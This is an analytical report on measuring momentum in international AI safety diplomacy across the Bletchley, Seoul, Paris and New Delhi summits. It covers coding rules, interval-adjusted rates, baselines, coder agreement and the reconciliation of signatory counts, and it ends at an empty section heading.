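# Measuring whether international AI safety diplomacy is gaining or losing momentum between summits

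## The AI summits and what momentum between them means

Since November 2023, governments have held four summits on artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. A fifth will take place in Geneva in June 2027. Heads of government and ministers attend, along with executives of the leading AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. The British government began the series to address AI safety, which here means preventing severe harm from advanced AI, as distinct from AI adoption, investment or access. Commentators have argued ever since about whether governments still care about safety, usually in terms of whether the summits are gaining or losing momentum. Such claims can be partly tested, because attendance, promises and budgets can be counted. But the answer depends heavily on which of several meanings of "momentum" is used.

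| Date | Host | Stated theme | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | Safe development of frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom (Seoul) | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
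| 16–21 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | "Demonstrable impact" and inclusive growth | New Delhi Declaration |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland (Geneva) | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | None yet |

### How the series developed

The Bletchley summit was small, and about 150 people took part, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They mostly discussed frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones of the day. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments present, including China and the United States, agreed that such models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also backed an international scientific report on the risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bolder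 ideas, such as turning the companies' voluntary promises into law and presuming a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, went onto a list for later summits. Neither of these two has appeared in the main text of any summit since.

At Seoul, six months later, the hosts added innovation and inclusion to safety as goals, The Korea Times (2024) reported. The meeting was still productive on safety, and sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These include publishing a safety framework, a company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces what the governments agreed. Leaders wanted an international network of bodies working on the science of AI safety. Ministers planned to define when the risk from a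 frontier model becomes severe, and hoped to have proposals for these thresholds ready before the Paris summit.

France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) prioritises access, innovation, jobs and sustainability. Safety gets one short paragraph, in which the signatories commend the work of Bletchley and Seoul and "note" the voluntary commitments made there, but do not mention the thresholds. India then called its meeting the AI Impact Summit, and the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) covers skills, energy efficiency, science and the spread of AI. It has a section on "secure and trusted AI" but never uses the words safety, risk or frontier. For Geneva, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the opportunities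 of AI and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" as the two priorities.

The summits are not based on a treaty. When officials in Brussels prepared the Paris statement for approval, they classified it as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument, in the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). Hosts more or less volunteer. In January 2026, three weeks before the New Delhi summit, Switzerland offered to host the next one and left the final decision to the Delhi meeting, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). The host's own ministries then prepare the summit.

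The series also has no permanent secretariat. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) suggested that such a body could track commitments and follow them up between meetings. Eighteen months later, an update under the same title (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) still described an ad hoc secretariat and agendas that each host drives. The nearest thing to a reporting duty is in the Seoul leaders' statement of intent, where they "intend" to "report progress" on safety science, without specifying a deadline, format or recipient.

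Nobody is obliged to report what happens after a summit. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) describes "clear frustration" among the people it consulted with summits that end in principles and no implementation. After the New Delhi summit, the non-profit Partnership on AI offered in *Building Momentum* to track past and future summit commitments itself. The record available for measuring momentum is lopsided because hosts have good reason to publish how many countries attended and signed, while evidence on whether anyone kept their promises depends on outsiders choosing to check.

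Governments also discuss AI safety outside the summits. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The G7 group of rich democracies brought AI executives to its leaders' meeting at Évian that June (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links government bodies that test and study AI models. It grew out of the Seoul statement of intent and was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United States and China, which together have about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, sometimes discuss AI safety directly. A subject that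 fades from the summits may have moved to one of these forums, and anyone who judges "international AI safety diplomacy" by the summits alone would miss it.

### Attention, commitment and follow-through

People who speak of momentum usually mean attention, commitments or follow-through, or all three at once. Attention is how much notice leaders give an issue, as shown by whether they turn up, what they talk about and how much the press writes. A commitment is a statement in an agreed text that a named party will do a specified thing. Follow-through is action after the meeting that carries out the commitment. One might expect the three to rise and fall together, since leaders who worry about an issue should promise more and do more about it.

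At Seoul, attention fell while commitment rose. Three weeks before the meeting, the Reuters article *Second global AI safety summit faces tough questions, lower turnout* (Coulter, 2024) predicted a smaller turnout than at Bletchley. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the think tank CSIS, later confirmed that attendance had fallen and that news coverage was a bit lower. Some of the drop was due to the format, since the leaders met by video, so it is weak evidence that they cared less. The Bletchley governments had expressed a shared concern and agreed in outline that states should test new models. At Seoul, named companies promised specific acts, including not developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had defined.

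Follow-through on the Seoul promises lagged. Nine months later, the Paris statement omitted the ministers' thresholds. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) after the New Delhi summit, reported that several of the companies that signed had still not released the safety frameworks they had pledged. The press coverage of Seoul was good evidence of a loss of momentum, while the summit's texts were good evidence that it was the high point of the series.

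The Seoul summit also gives a small reason to treat early reports with caution. The privacy professionals' association IAPP, citing Reuters, reported in *Second global AI Safety Summit drawing less global interest* (April 2024) that Canada and the Netherlands had declined their invitations. Canada still appears on the leaders' declaration, and both countries appear on the ministers' statement.

Here, momentum means a sustained rise in attention, commitment or follow-through on AI safety over one or more intervals, where an interval is the time between the end of one summit and the start of the next. Stagnation is the absence of such a rise. A figure can be high without rising. The Paris organisers counted participants from over 100 countries, and IAPS reports that delegates at New Delhi also came from over 100 countries. Participation at both summits was far above Bletchley's, but these figures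 don't show whether it rose from Paris to New Delhi, because "over 100" is only a lower bound.

An increase can also be mistaken for a high level. Since the word "safety" is absent from the New Delhi Declaration, a single mention in a Geneva text would be an increase, but safety would still get far less attention than it did in 2023. A reader told that attention to safety is "up" or "high" therefore needs to know its level at the previous summit.

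### Two readings of the record

On one reading, the summit series is a growing success, despite having no charter or staff of its own. It began as a one-off British initiative with 29 names on its declaration, and the New Delhi list has 92. New Delhi was also the first summit in the series hosted by a Global South country, and more than 20 heads of state attended. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, called the summits "the central venue for international collaboration on AI governance" in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) and saw them turning from ad hoc gatherings into a regular process. Swissinfo (2026) reported that Switzerland will host next, followed by the United Arab Emirates in 2028.

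Velasco and colleagues observed in 2025 that hosts had put real political effort into the early summits partly because each could shape the agenda to its own priorities, and that many countries might see a programme confined to the dangers of advanced AI as one-sided. If that is right, attracting so many leaders depends partly on having a wider agenda. The summits then give those leaders a chance to discuss safety, though they may not take it.

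Critics think the summits have drifted away from safety. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was in Paris, gives the bluntest account in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, while the new scientific report was discussed in a back room and companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels around the city. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he was not there to talk about AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh judged that the organisers had "excised" risk rather than just given it a lower priority. The pattern continued a year later in India, where the government announced investment pledges of more than $250 billion around its summit, and the companies' new commitments concerned sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. IAPS called this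 a retreat from the commitments made in Seoul, and a comparison of the texts plainly supports that view.

On AI safety, the drift reading is better supported than the growth reading, because almost all the evidence for growth concerns AI in general. Ninety-two endorsements of a text that leaves out safety are not evidence of commitment to safety. But the critics' case is strongest on what happened in the main hall and in the official documents, and much weaker on follow-through. The scientific report that governments backed at Bletchley continued after the declarations changed subject. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is its second full edition, published in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit, with representatives of 29 nations on its advisory panel. And if companies only partly kept the strong promises they made in Seoul in 2024, the weaker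 promises of 2026 may be a smaller loss in practice than on paper.

The two camps hardly disagree about the facts. Velasco and colleagues accept both sides' facts in their 2026 update, crediting the series with growth in scale and participation but asking that this not come at the expense of work on frontier AI. The camps differ in their choice of indicator, a countable stand-in for something that can't be observed directly, such as political will. Countries attending, leaders present and future hosts all point to growth, while references to severe risk in the agreed texts and the content of the company pledges point to drift. An analyst who picks indicators from only one group has more or less settled the answer before collecting any data.

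The indicators can even conflict within a single document, because a text that requires less is easier to sign. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the Paris statement. The British government's stated reasons included that it did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", so at least one missing signature came from a government that wanted a stronger text on security. Both countries then endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. By signature count, this is a gain for the series, even though the declaration contains less about AI safety than the Paris statement.

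## Fixing the question, the time window and the baseline

People use "momentum" for opposite things, sometimes about the same meeting. Velasco and colleagues used it in 2026 for the growth of the summit series. In *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), DFRLab hopes that "Delhi's momentum" will carry forward, but also criticizes the New Delhi Declaration for having no specific commitments on enforceable safety standards. CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes in its commentary *AI Summitry* that the Bletchley world of testing and shared research "has vanished". None of these statements can be shown to be false as written, because none specifies whose attention is meant, what they are paying attention to, and what period to compare it with.

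### A sentence that could be false

RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* comes closer. It claims that in Paris "political momentum waned in the main hall" while the side events made progress. That at least separates the leaders from the specialists, though it still needs a measure and an earlier date. A version of the claim that someone could test in December 2026 might be:

> The 29 signatories of the Bletchley Declaration took fewer joint actions on AI safety between 21 February and 5 December 2026 than in the same number of days after the Paris summit.

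A joint action here is a dated, public act by at least two of the signatories, such as an agreement, an official meeting or a published test of a model. Anyone with a list of such acts can check the claim. It covers only the 29 original signatories because the membership of the summit series has changed so much. If the newcomers mostly care about access to AI, average interest in safety across all members would fall even if every original signatory cared as much as before.

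The sentence covers only one kind of activity. A claim about leaders' speeches or the wording of declarations needs its own sentence and may get a different answer.

### A written rule for AI safety

Published definitions of AI safety differ on whether it covers malicious misuse, which greatly affects what gets counted. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) restricts safety to unintended harm, while the glossary of the international scientific report by Bengio and colleagues also includes harm from malicious misuse. An agreement to stop terrorists using AI to design a pathogen is therefore about safety only under the second definition. The rule below includes misuse because the Bletchley and Seoul summits clearly did.

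Definitions can also shift during the measurement period. The 2025 edition of the scientific report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition dropped these topics to focus on frontier risks. An analyst who defined "AI safety" as whatever the report covers would have unknowingly changed the definition between the Paris and New Delhi summits.

A good model for a written rule is the codebook that Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, describe for their database of AI laws and policies. Most of its 77 categories have a detailed definition, and the harder ones come with sample text and keywords. Annotators count only what a document states or clearly and directly implies. In 2024 they still labelled documents as a whole, which is too coarse for summits, because the Bletchley and Paris texts would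 both get a "yes" for safety. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) adapted the same categories to individual passages. For summit texts the sentence is a convenient unit:

> Mark a sentence "safety" if it concerns preventing, measuring or preparing for severe harm from advanced general-purpose AI, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of control. Severe harm means many deaths, the breakdown of essential services, or damage on a similar scale. The sentence must state or directly imply this. The word "safety" is neither necessary nor sufficient. If in doubt, mark "no" and flag the sentence as borderline.

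The last line adapts a default from *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), whose coders choose the lower score unless the evidence is explicit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that ministers in Seoul planned to set risk thresholds, "including in building biological and chemical weapons". That plan is a clear "yes", but many items are harder to judge.

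Some statements about cybersecurity count, such as a sentence about advanced AI helping attackers shut down a power grid. The New Delhi signatories' recognition of "the importance of security in AI systems" is worth flagging but does not count, because it could refer to ordinary data protection.

This report excludes child protection from AI safety diplomacy, a choice some readers will dislike. Kyle (2025), then the British technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the country's newly renamed AI Security Institute would work on AI-enabled child sexual abuse as well as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The harm to each victim is grave, but much of it doesn't depend on the most advanced models, and including a large, separate field of police work could hide changes in AI safety diplomacy. A keyword search would mix child protection with AI safety. Before the G7's 2026 summit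 at Évian, for example, Scott expected leaders to discuss both AI safety and "online safety for minors" (*G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*).

A sentence that mentions "trustworthy AI" is coded "no" unless it also specifies a severe harm. The rule has to apply as strictly to Bletchley as to New Delhi, so the opening line of the Bletchley Declaration, that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", is also a "no". The word will come up again at Geneva, where the motto includes "trust". Coders should also stick to one language, because the Swiss government's English wording of its second priority includes "safe", while the French agency report in La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) has only "fiables et responsables" (reliable and responsible).

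Access to computing power is the most political case. In a foreword to the 2026 scientific report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for India and the Global South safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power is also essential. To some extent, the rule does build in the priorities of the rich countries that started the series. The best remedy is to report access as a second category alongside safety, because merging the two would count a summit devoted to cheap computing as a safety summit. Computing power for a government body that tests dangerous models would still count as safety.

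The G7's AI commitments show how much the result depends on the rule. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports that 21 of the 24 AI commitments at the 2018 Charlevoix summit dealt with risks, compared with eight in 2025, out of a total he gives as both 47 and 49. These figures are decent evidence that leaders now talk less about the downsides of AI in general, but they provide almost no evidence about changes in attention to AI safety as defined here, which was already close to zero in the 2018 text. The 2018 commitments are largely about privacy, training and the participation of women. Only three of those he lists contain the word "safety", and none specifies a severe harm.

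### Intervals of unequal length

The gap between summits has grown each time. Each gap in the table runs from the last day of one summit to the first day of the next, and a month is counted as 30.44 days.

| Interval | Dates | Days | Months | Ten events, as a monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park to Seoul | 2 November 2023 – 21 May 2024 | 201 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| Seoul to Paris | 22 May 2024 – 10 February 2025 | 264 | 8.7 | 1.2 |
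| Paris to New Delhi | 11 February 2025 – 16 February 2026 | 370 | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| New Delhi to Geneva | 21 February 2026 – 21 June 2027 | 485 | 15.9 | 0.6 |

Sources give different dates for the New Delhi summit. The table uses IAPS's dates, while an Indian government page, NeGD's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, gives 18–19 February. The choice changes the last interval by two days in 485, so it hardly matters which dates an analyst uses, provided they are used consistently.

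The length of the interval matters much more. Suppose an analyst finds 10 joint actions between Bletchley and Seoul and 15 between Paris and New Delhi. The raw count has risen by half, but the monthly rate has fallen from 1.5 to 1.2, or by nearly a fifth. If the intervals keep getting longer, raw counts will tend to show growth even when governments are doing less.

Monthly rates can still mislead, because activity bunches around summits. Both editions of the scientific report, for example, came out within a few weeks of a summit. Events just after a summit can also fall in a later interval than the work behind them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reports that Kyle announced the British institute's new name three days after the Paris summit, so the announcement belongs to the third interval, although officials had presumably prepared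 it during the second.

As of 5 December 2026, 287 days of the current interval have passed and 198 remain. Comparing it with the whole of an earlier interval would count the busy final weeks only for the earlier one. A fair comparison uses the first 287 days of the earlier interval, which after Paris ran to 25 November 2025. The two earliest intervals lasted less than 287 days, so neither has a matching period.

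Even this comparison is a bit unfair to 2026. On 25 November 2025 the next summit was only 83 days away, and officials were probably already preparing for it. A second check can therefore match the time remaining. The New Delhi summit was 198 days off on 2 August 2025, 172 days after Paris. If activity in 2026 is lower on both clocks, the calendar is a less likely explanation. (The same check is useless for Seoul, since 198 days before that summit Bletchley had been over for three days.)

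### Compared with what, and as a share of what

The choice of baseline alone can determine whether momentum appears to be rising or falling. By Kirton's count, G7 leaders made 24 commitments on AI in 2018, two in total over the next four years, and six in 2023. The 2023 summit therefore looks like a steep decline if the baseline is 2018 and a revival if it is 2022.

Critics of the summits usually choose Bletchley as the baseline. Because that meeting was held to discuss safety, almost any later summit with a broader purpose will look like a retreat. Bletchley is a fair baseline for judging whether the series has kept its original purpose. The previous interval between summits is a better baseline for judging whether momentum is fading now, with the Bletchley comparison reported alongside it.

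Converting a count into a share of a total can also reverse a ranking. Scott found 3,927 words on AI and other digital subjects in the G7 leaders' texts of 2023, or 13% of the total, and 2,157 in those of 2025, or 43% of a much shorter total. Digital subjects got fewer words in 2025 but a far larger share of the text, and an analyst who reports only one of these results should explain why.

For the summits there are at least three candidates:

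- All AI diplomacy by the same governments. Using it shows whether safety is losing ground to other AI subjects, and it is the best default for joint actions.
- All business at the summit. This works if the units match, as with safety sentences over all sentences. It fails for safety events per participant, because Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (2026) gives 100 participants for Bletchley and 600,000 for New Delhi, and no programme of safety events could grow that fast.
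- The pace of AI capability. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If diplomacy stood still over that year, it fell behind the problem.

The comparison with AI capability probably matters most for safety, but dividing the count of diplomatic meetings by capability doesn't give a useful measure. Nobody knows how many meetings are needed when the length of tasks AI can complete triples, and nearly any diplomatic record would look like failure. It is better to report capability beside the count.

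### Whether two coders agree

A rule that only its author can apply isn't much use. Two people should code the same sentences without conferring, and then compare. The plain percentage of agreement flatters them, because when safety sentences are rare, two coders who guessed would still agree on most of the "no" answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of sentences that the coders labelled the same way, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

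Suppose two coders read 50 sentences and each marks 15 of them, or 30%, as safety.

| | B: safety | B: not safety |
|---|---|---|
| A: safety | 11 | 4 |
| A: not safety | 4 | 31 |

They agree on 42 sentences, so p_o is 0.84. By chance, they would both say "safety" 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the time and "not safety" 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the time, so p_e is 0.58. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.62.

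That is usable, but the share of safety sentences could still be anything from 22% (the 11 the coders agree on) to 38% (the 19 that at least one of them marked), depending on how they settle their eight disputes. A five-point difference between two declarations would therefore mean very little.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low when almost every sentence gets the same code. If one coder finds no safety sentence in the New Delhi Declaration and the other finds one, kappa is zero even though they agree on every other sentence. The coders should therefore calculate kappa on sentences pooled from several summits. Arnold and colleagues, whose categories were also very unevenly used, reported Gwet's AC1, a statistic designed for such data. It was 0.83 overall but only 0.43 for the lowest-scoring category.

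Coders tend to agree less when a question needs more judgement. In Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people halt AI systems, two coders agreed on 91% of incidents in a preliminary screen, 80% when identifying the mechanism used and 60% when judging whether stopping was feasible. In summit texts, coders are likely to disagree most about "severe". Low agreement often means the coding rule is vague. In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026), a study of AI use in open-source software, one coder had read "AI governance" much more broadly than the other, so the researchers split the category into three and recoded all 50 projects. Recoding only the disputed projects would have left the rest under the old rule.

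The second coder can be an AI model, with some checking. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* compared five models with six human reviewers before using one to classify over 950 documents, but the comparison covered only six documents, which seems a small sample. *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) froze its definitions before a model did the final coding, and kept the evidence and reasoning for every label. Freezing the definitions is a useful precaution because a model can recode every declaration in minutes, which makes it very tempting to adjust the rule until the result looks right.

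### The recording sheet and the rule for a fall

The same temptation applies to the verdict. Perez deposited the coding instrument in a public registry before coding the full set of incidents, and an analyst of summits can do the same with a single page. That page should also give a cutoff date. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses how ready 24 countries are to handle AI risks, states that its data stop at 31 August 2026 and that it leaves out military uses. Stating these limits lets readers distinguish deliberate omissions from oversights.

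| Item | Entry for the December 2026 reading |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer joint actions on AI safety per month since New Delhi than at the same stage after Paris |
| Whose actions | The 29 signatories of the Bletchley Declaration |
| Coding rule | Full text, version number and date frozen |
| Borderline rulings | Cybersecurity: only severe harm from advanced AI. Child protection, trustworthy AI, access to computing power: no, unless tied to such harm |
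| Current window | 21 February to 5 December 2026 (287 days) |
| Main comparison | 11 February to 25 November 2025 (287 days) |
| Second comparison | 11 February to 2 August 2025 (172 days) |
| Counts and monthly rates | Strict: ___ Including borderline items: ___ |
| Denominator | All joint actions on AI by the same governments: ___ |
| Coders | Names, number of items coded twice, two-by-two table, kappa. Below 0.6: revise the rule and recode everything |
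| Sources and cutoff | List of places searched; nothing after 5 December 2026 |

The rule for the verdict goes at the bottom of the page, before anyone starts counting:

Momentum counts as falling if the monthly rate is at least 25% lower than in the main comparison period and also lower than in the second, safety's share of all joint actions on AI has dropped since the main comparison period, and all of this still holds with borderline items included. It counts as rising if the same tests are met in the opposite direction. Any other result counts as no clear change.

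If the analyst finds 12 joint actions in the 287 days after Paris, nine or fewer since New Delhi would meet the first test for a fall, and 15 or more would meet the first test for a rise. The 25% threshold is a judgement, and someone else might reasonably choose one third. With counts this small, one or two postponed meetings would be enough to change the result if the threshold were lower.

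## Counting who attends and who signs

Attendance and signatures are the easiest indicators to collect because counting them doesn't require interpreting a text. Apart from a few late signatures, they change only when a summit takes place, so in December 2026 the latest figures are still from New Delhi. Published totals for the same summit often differ, so the table uses official lists where they exist and counts countries separately from organisations.

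| Text | Countries signing by the close | Organisations | Later additions | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 | EU | New Zealand | 28 governments |
| Seoul leaders' texts | 10 | EU | None recorded | Online session |
| Seoul ministers' statement | 27 | EU | None recorded | 20 governments |
| Paris statement | 58 | EU, African Union Commission | Perhaps three countries | Participants from "over 100 countries" |
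| New Delhi Declaration | 86 | EU, International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) | Four names | Delegates from over 100 countries |

### Why the totals disagree

The country count for Bletchley can be 27, 28 or 29. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 27 governments and leaves out the host. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) says that 27 countries attended, probably for that reason. Adding the United Kingdom gives 28, which is also the number of original signatories to the declaration, but the attendance list has New Zealand where the declaration had Chile. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024, bringing the number of signatories to 29.

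More countries signed at Seoul than attended. The participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has 20 governments, but 27 countries signed the ministers' statement, including eight that are not on the list: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. The list evidently covers the ministers' day, because it includes China, which took no part in the leaders' session. Government attendance therefore fell from 28 at the first summit to 20 at Seoul, while the number of signatory countries fell by only one. The press report that the Netherlands had declined its invitation may have been right about attendance, even though it signed.

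Paris has the messiest record. The copy of the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries and two organisations, which matches the "60 signatories so far" in Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) attributes its count of 61 countries to the French presidency, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64 signatories. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists 73 entries because it includes bodies such as UNESCO, the consumer group BEUC and the software company Hugging Face. It also has 58 country entries, but only because it lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. The three extra countries in the French count could be late signatories or organisations miscounted as countries. Without their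 names, 58 is the safer number.

The New Delhi figures can be reconciled, although they look just as inconsistent. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) explains that the total of 88 announced on 21 February consisted of 86 countries and two organisations. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 names, including Bangladesh, which joined after that announcement. Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports "89 countries and the EU", which is the same 91 without IFAD, the second organisation. One more signatory has since brought the total to 92.

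The simplest remedy is to count only countries, as of the day the host announces the result, and to list later additions separately. Older texts have had longer to collect signatures, so comparing current totals would slightly favour them.

Another problem with attendance figures is that they often count different people, so the following three can all be true. The Paris statement's "over 100 countries" covers participants of every kind, including companies and researchers. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says that Australia joined "over 90 other countries". A group photo caption in Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) mentions leaders and senior representatives from more than 30 countries.

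### Breadth and coverage

Breadth is the number of countries that sign. Coverage is the share of states that sign among those hosting leading AI developers. The table counts the United States, China and the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, as host states.

| Text | United States | China | United Kingdom | Breadth | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed | 28 | 100% |
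| Seoul ministers' statement | Signed | Took part, did not sign | Signed | 27 | 67% |
| Paris statement | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | 58 | 33% |
| New Delhi Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed | 86 | 100% |

Between Bletchley and Paris, breadth doubled while coverage fell from three states to one. An analyst who tracked only breadth would have reported strong growth just as the country with the most leading developers declined to sign. Both figures rose at New Delhi, so they do not consistently move in opposite directions.

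With only three states in the denominator, one signature changes coverage by 33 percentage points. Leaving out the United Kingdom, because Google DeepMind has an American owner, gives coverage of 100%, 50%, 50% and 100% across the four summits. Adding France, the home of Mistral, to the original three gives 100%, 75%, 50% and 100%. Paris is lowest or tied for lowest in each case, but coverage does not fall between Seoul and Paris if the United Kingdom is left out. Weighting the states equally probably also overstates coverage at Paris. Half of the 40 industry bodies at Bletchley had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

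The list of signatories also broadened less in Paris than its length suggests, because EU member states account for 21 of the net increase of 30 countries. Six of them had signed at Bletchley, alongside the EU itself, and all 27 signed in Paris. Outside the EU, the number of signatory countries rose by nine in Paris, from 22 to 31, and then by 28 in New Delhi, to 59.

A count of signatures should also record why a government did not sign. China's name is missing from the leaders' texts at Seoul. Michigan Public (2024) reported, citing the South Korean presidential office, that China did not plan to join the leaders' online session, but according to CSIS the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting. If so, its absence from the leaders' texts was not a refusal to sign. China did take part in the ministers' talks in person but did not sign their statement, and the UK government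 gave no reason when it announced the result.

The two refusals in Paris are also hard to interpret. Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately explain its refusal, while a British spokesperson said the country would sign only what was in its national interest. HRD reported another British explanation, that the text lacked practical detail on global governance, which fits Britain's complaint about national security. The low signatory coverage in Paris therefore strongly suggests that the text failed to unite the main AI powers, but it is weak evidence that all of them had lost interest in safety.

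An analyst should use at least five codes: signed, took part without signing, stayed away, not invited, and joined later. A single yes-or-no column would hide the difference between China's positions on the two Seoul texts.

### Companies and civil society

The Bletchley list has 40 entries for industry, 46 for academia and civil society, and seven for international organisations. Not all entries are independent, since Google and Google DeepMind appear separately. About half of the 46 academia and civil society entries are universities or learned academies, and the group also includes the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, and the African Union's human rights commission. Reporting "46 civil society groups" would therefore roughly double the true figure.

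Being on the list also doesn't guarantee influence. Taylor Wessing's *The AI Safety Summit*, a law firm's commentary, noted complaints about civil society's role even at Bletchley, where the list had more entries for civil society than for industry. In Paris, some non-governmental groups went further and signed the statement alongside states, if Digital Watch's longer list is right. Their signatures show that they supported the statement, but not whether they helped negotiate it or which of them work on severe risks.

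Tracking individual organisations is more useful than tracking the total. The first five academic and civil society bodies on the alphabetical Seoul list, from the Ada Lovelace Institute to the Future of Life Institute, had all attended Bletchley. Partnership on AI attended Bletchley and is on the longer list of Paris signatories. If specialist groups like these stopped coming while the total grew, the total would not show the loss of safety expertise.

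Attendance is a weak measure of momentum for companies because the biggest developers keep attending. The heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all went to New Delhi. IAPS reports that executives there said human-level AI could be only years away, but the declaration did not reflect that urgency.

### What distorts the counts

The early counts mostly measure whom the hosts invited. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes a plan to bring together "a small number of countries" and other participants who had already thought about the subject. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), Matt Clifford, who led the preparations, expected about 100 people, partly because the venue was small. CSIS says Seoul followed the same invitation list. The totals of 28 and 27 are therefore almost no evidence of how many governments would have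 liked to come, and the jump to 58 in Paris partly reflects less restrictive invitations. An acceptance rate would be better than a count, but it requires a list of everyone the host invited.

The New Delhi summit had a large exhibition attached, and The Week's *PM to inaugurate expo opening ceremony of India AI Impact Summit* (2025) reported that Prime Minister Modi was due to open both. The Indian government counted more than 500,000 attendees, according to Vajiram & Ravi's *Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). Most of them presumably came for the exhibition, so the figure is better compared with trade fair attendance, and an analyst interested in diplomacy can ignore it.

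Hosts also want a long list of signatories for its own sake. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) opens with participants from "(number) countries", for the organisers to fill in once they knew the total. The final text dropped the number, but the government's official magazine, New India Samachar (2026), printed the 91 endorsements beside a Guinness World Record for 250,946 people taking a "Responsible AI Pledge" in 24 hours. Other governments may sign partly to stay on good terms with an important host, a motive that has little to do with AI.

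More countries also sign when a text requires little of them. The New Delhi signatories include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and China. Getting all six to sign probably took both admirable diplomacy and a text with very few demands. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments".

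### When broad participation is evidence about safety

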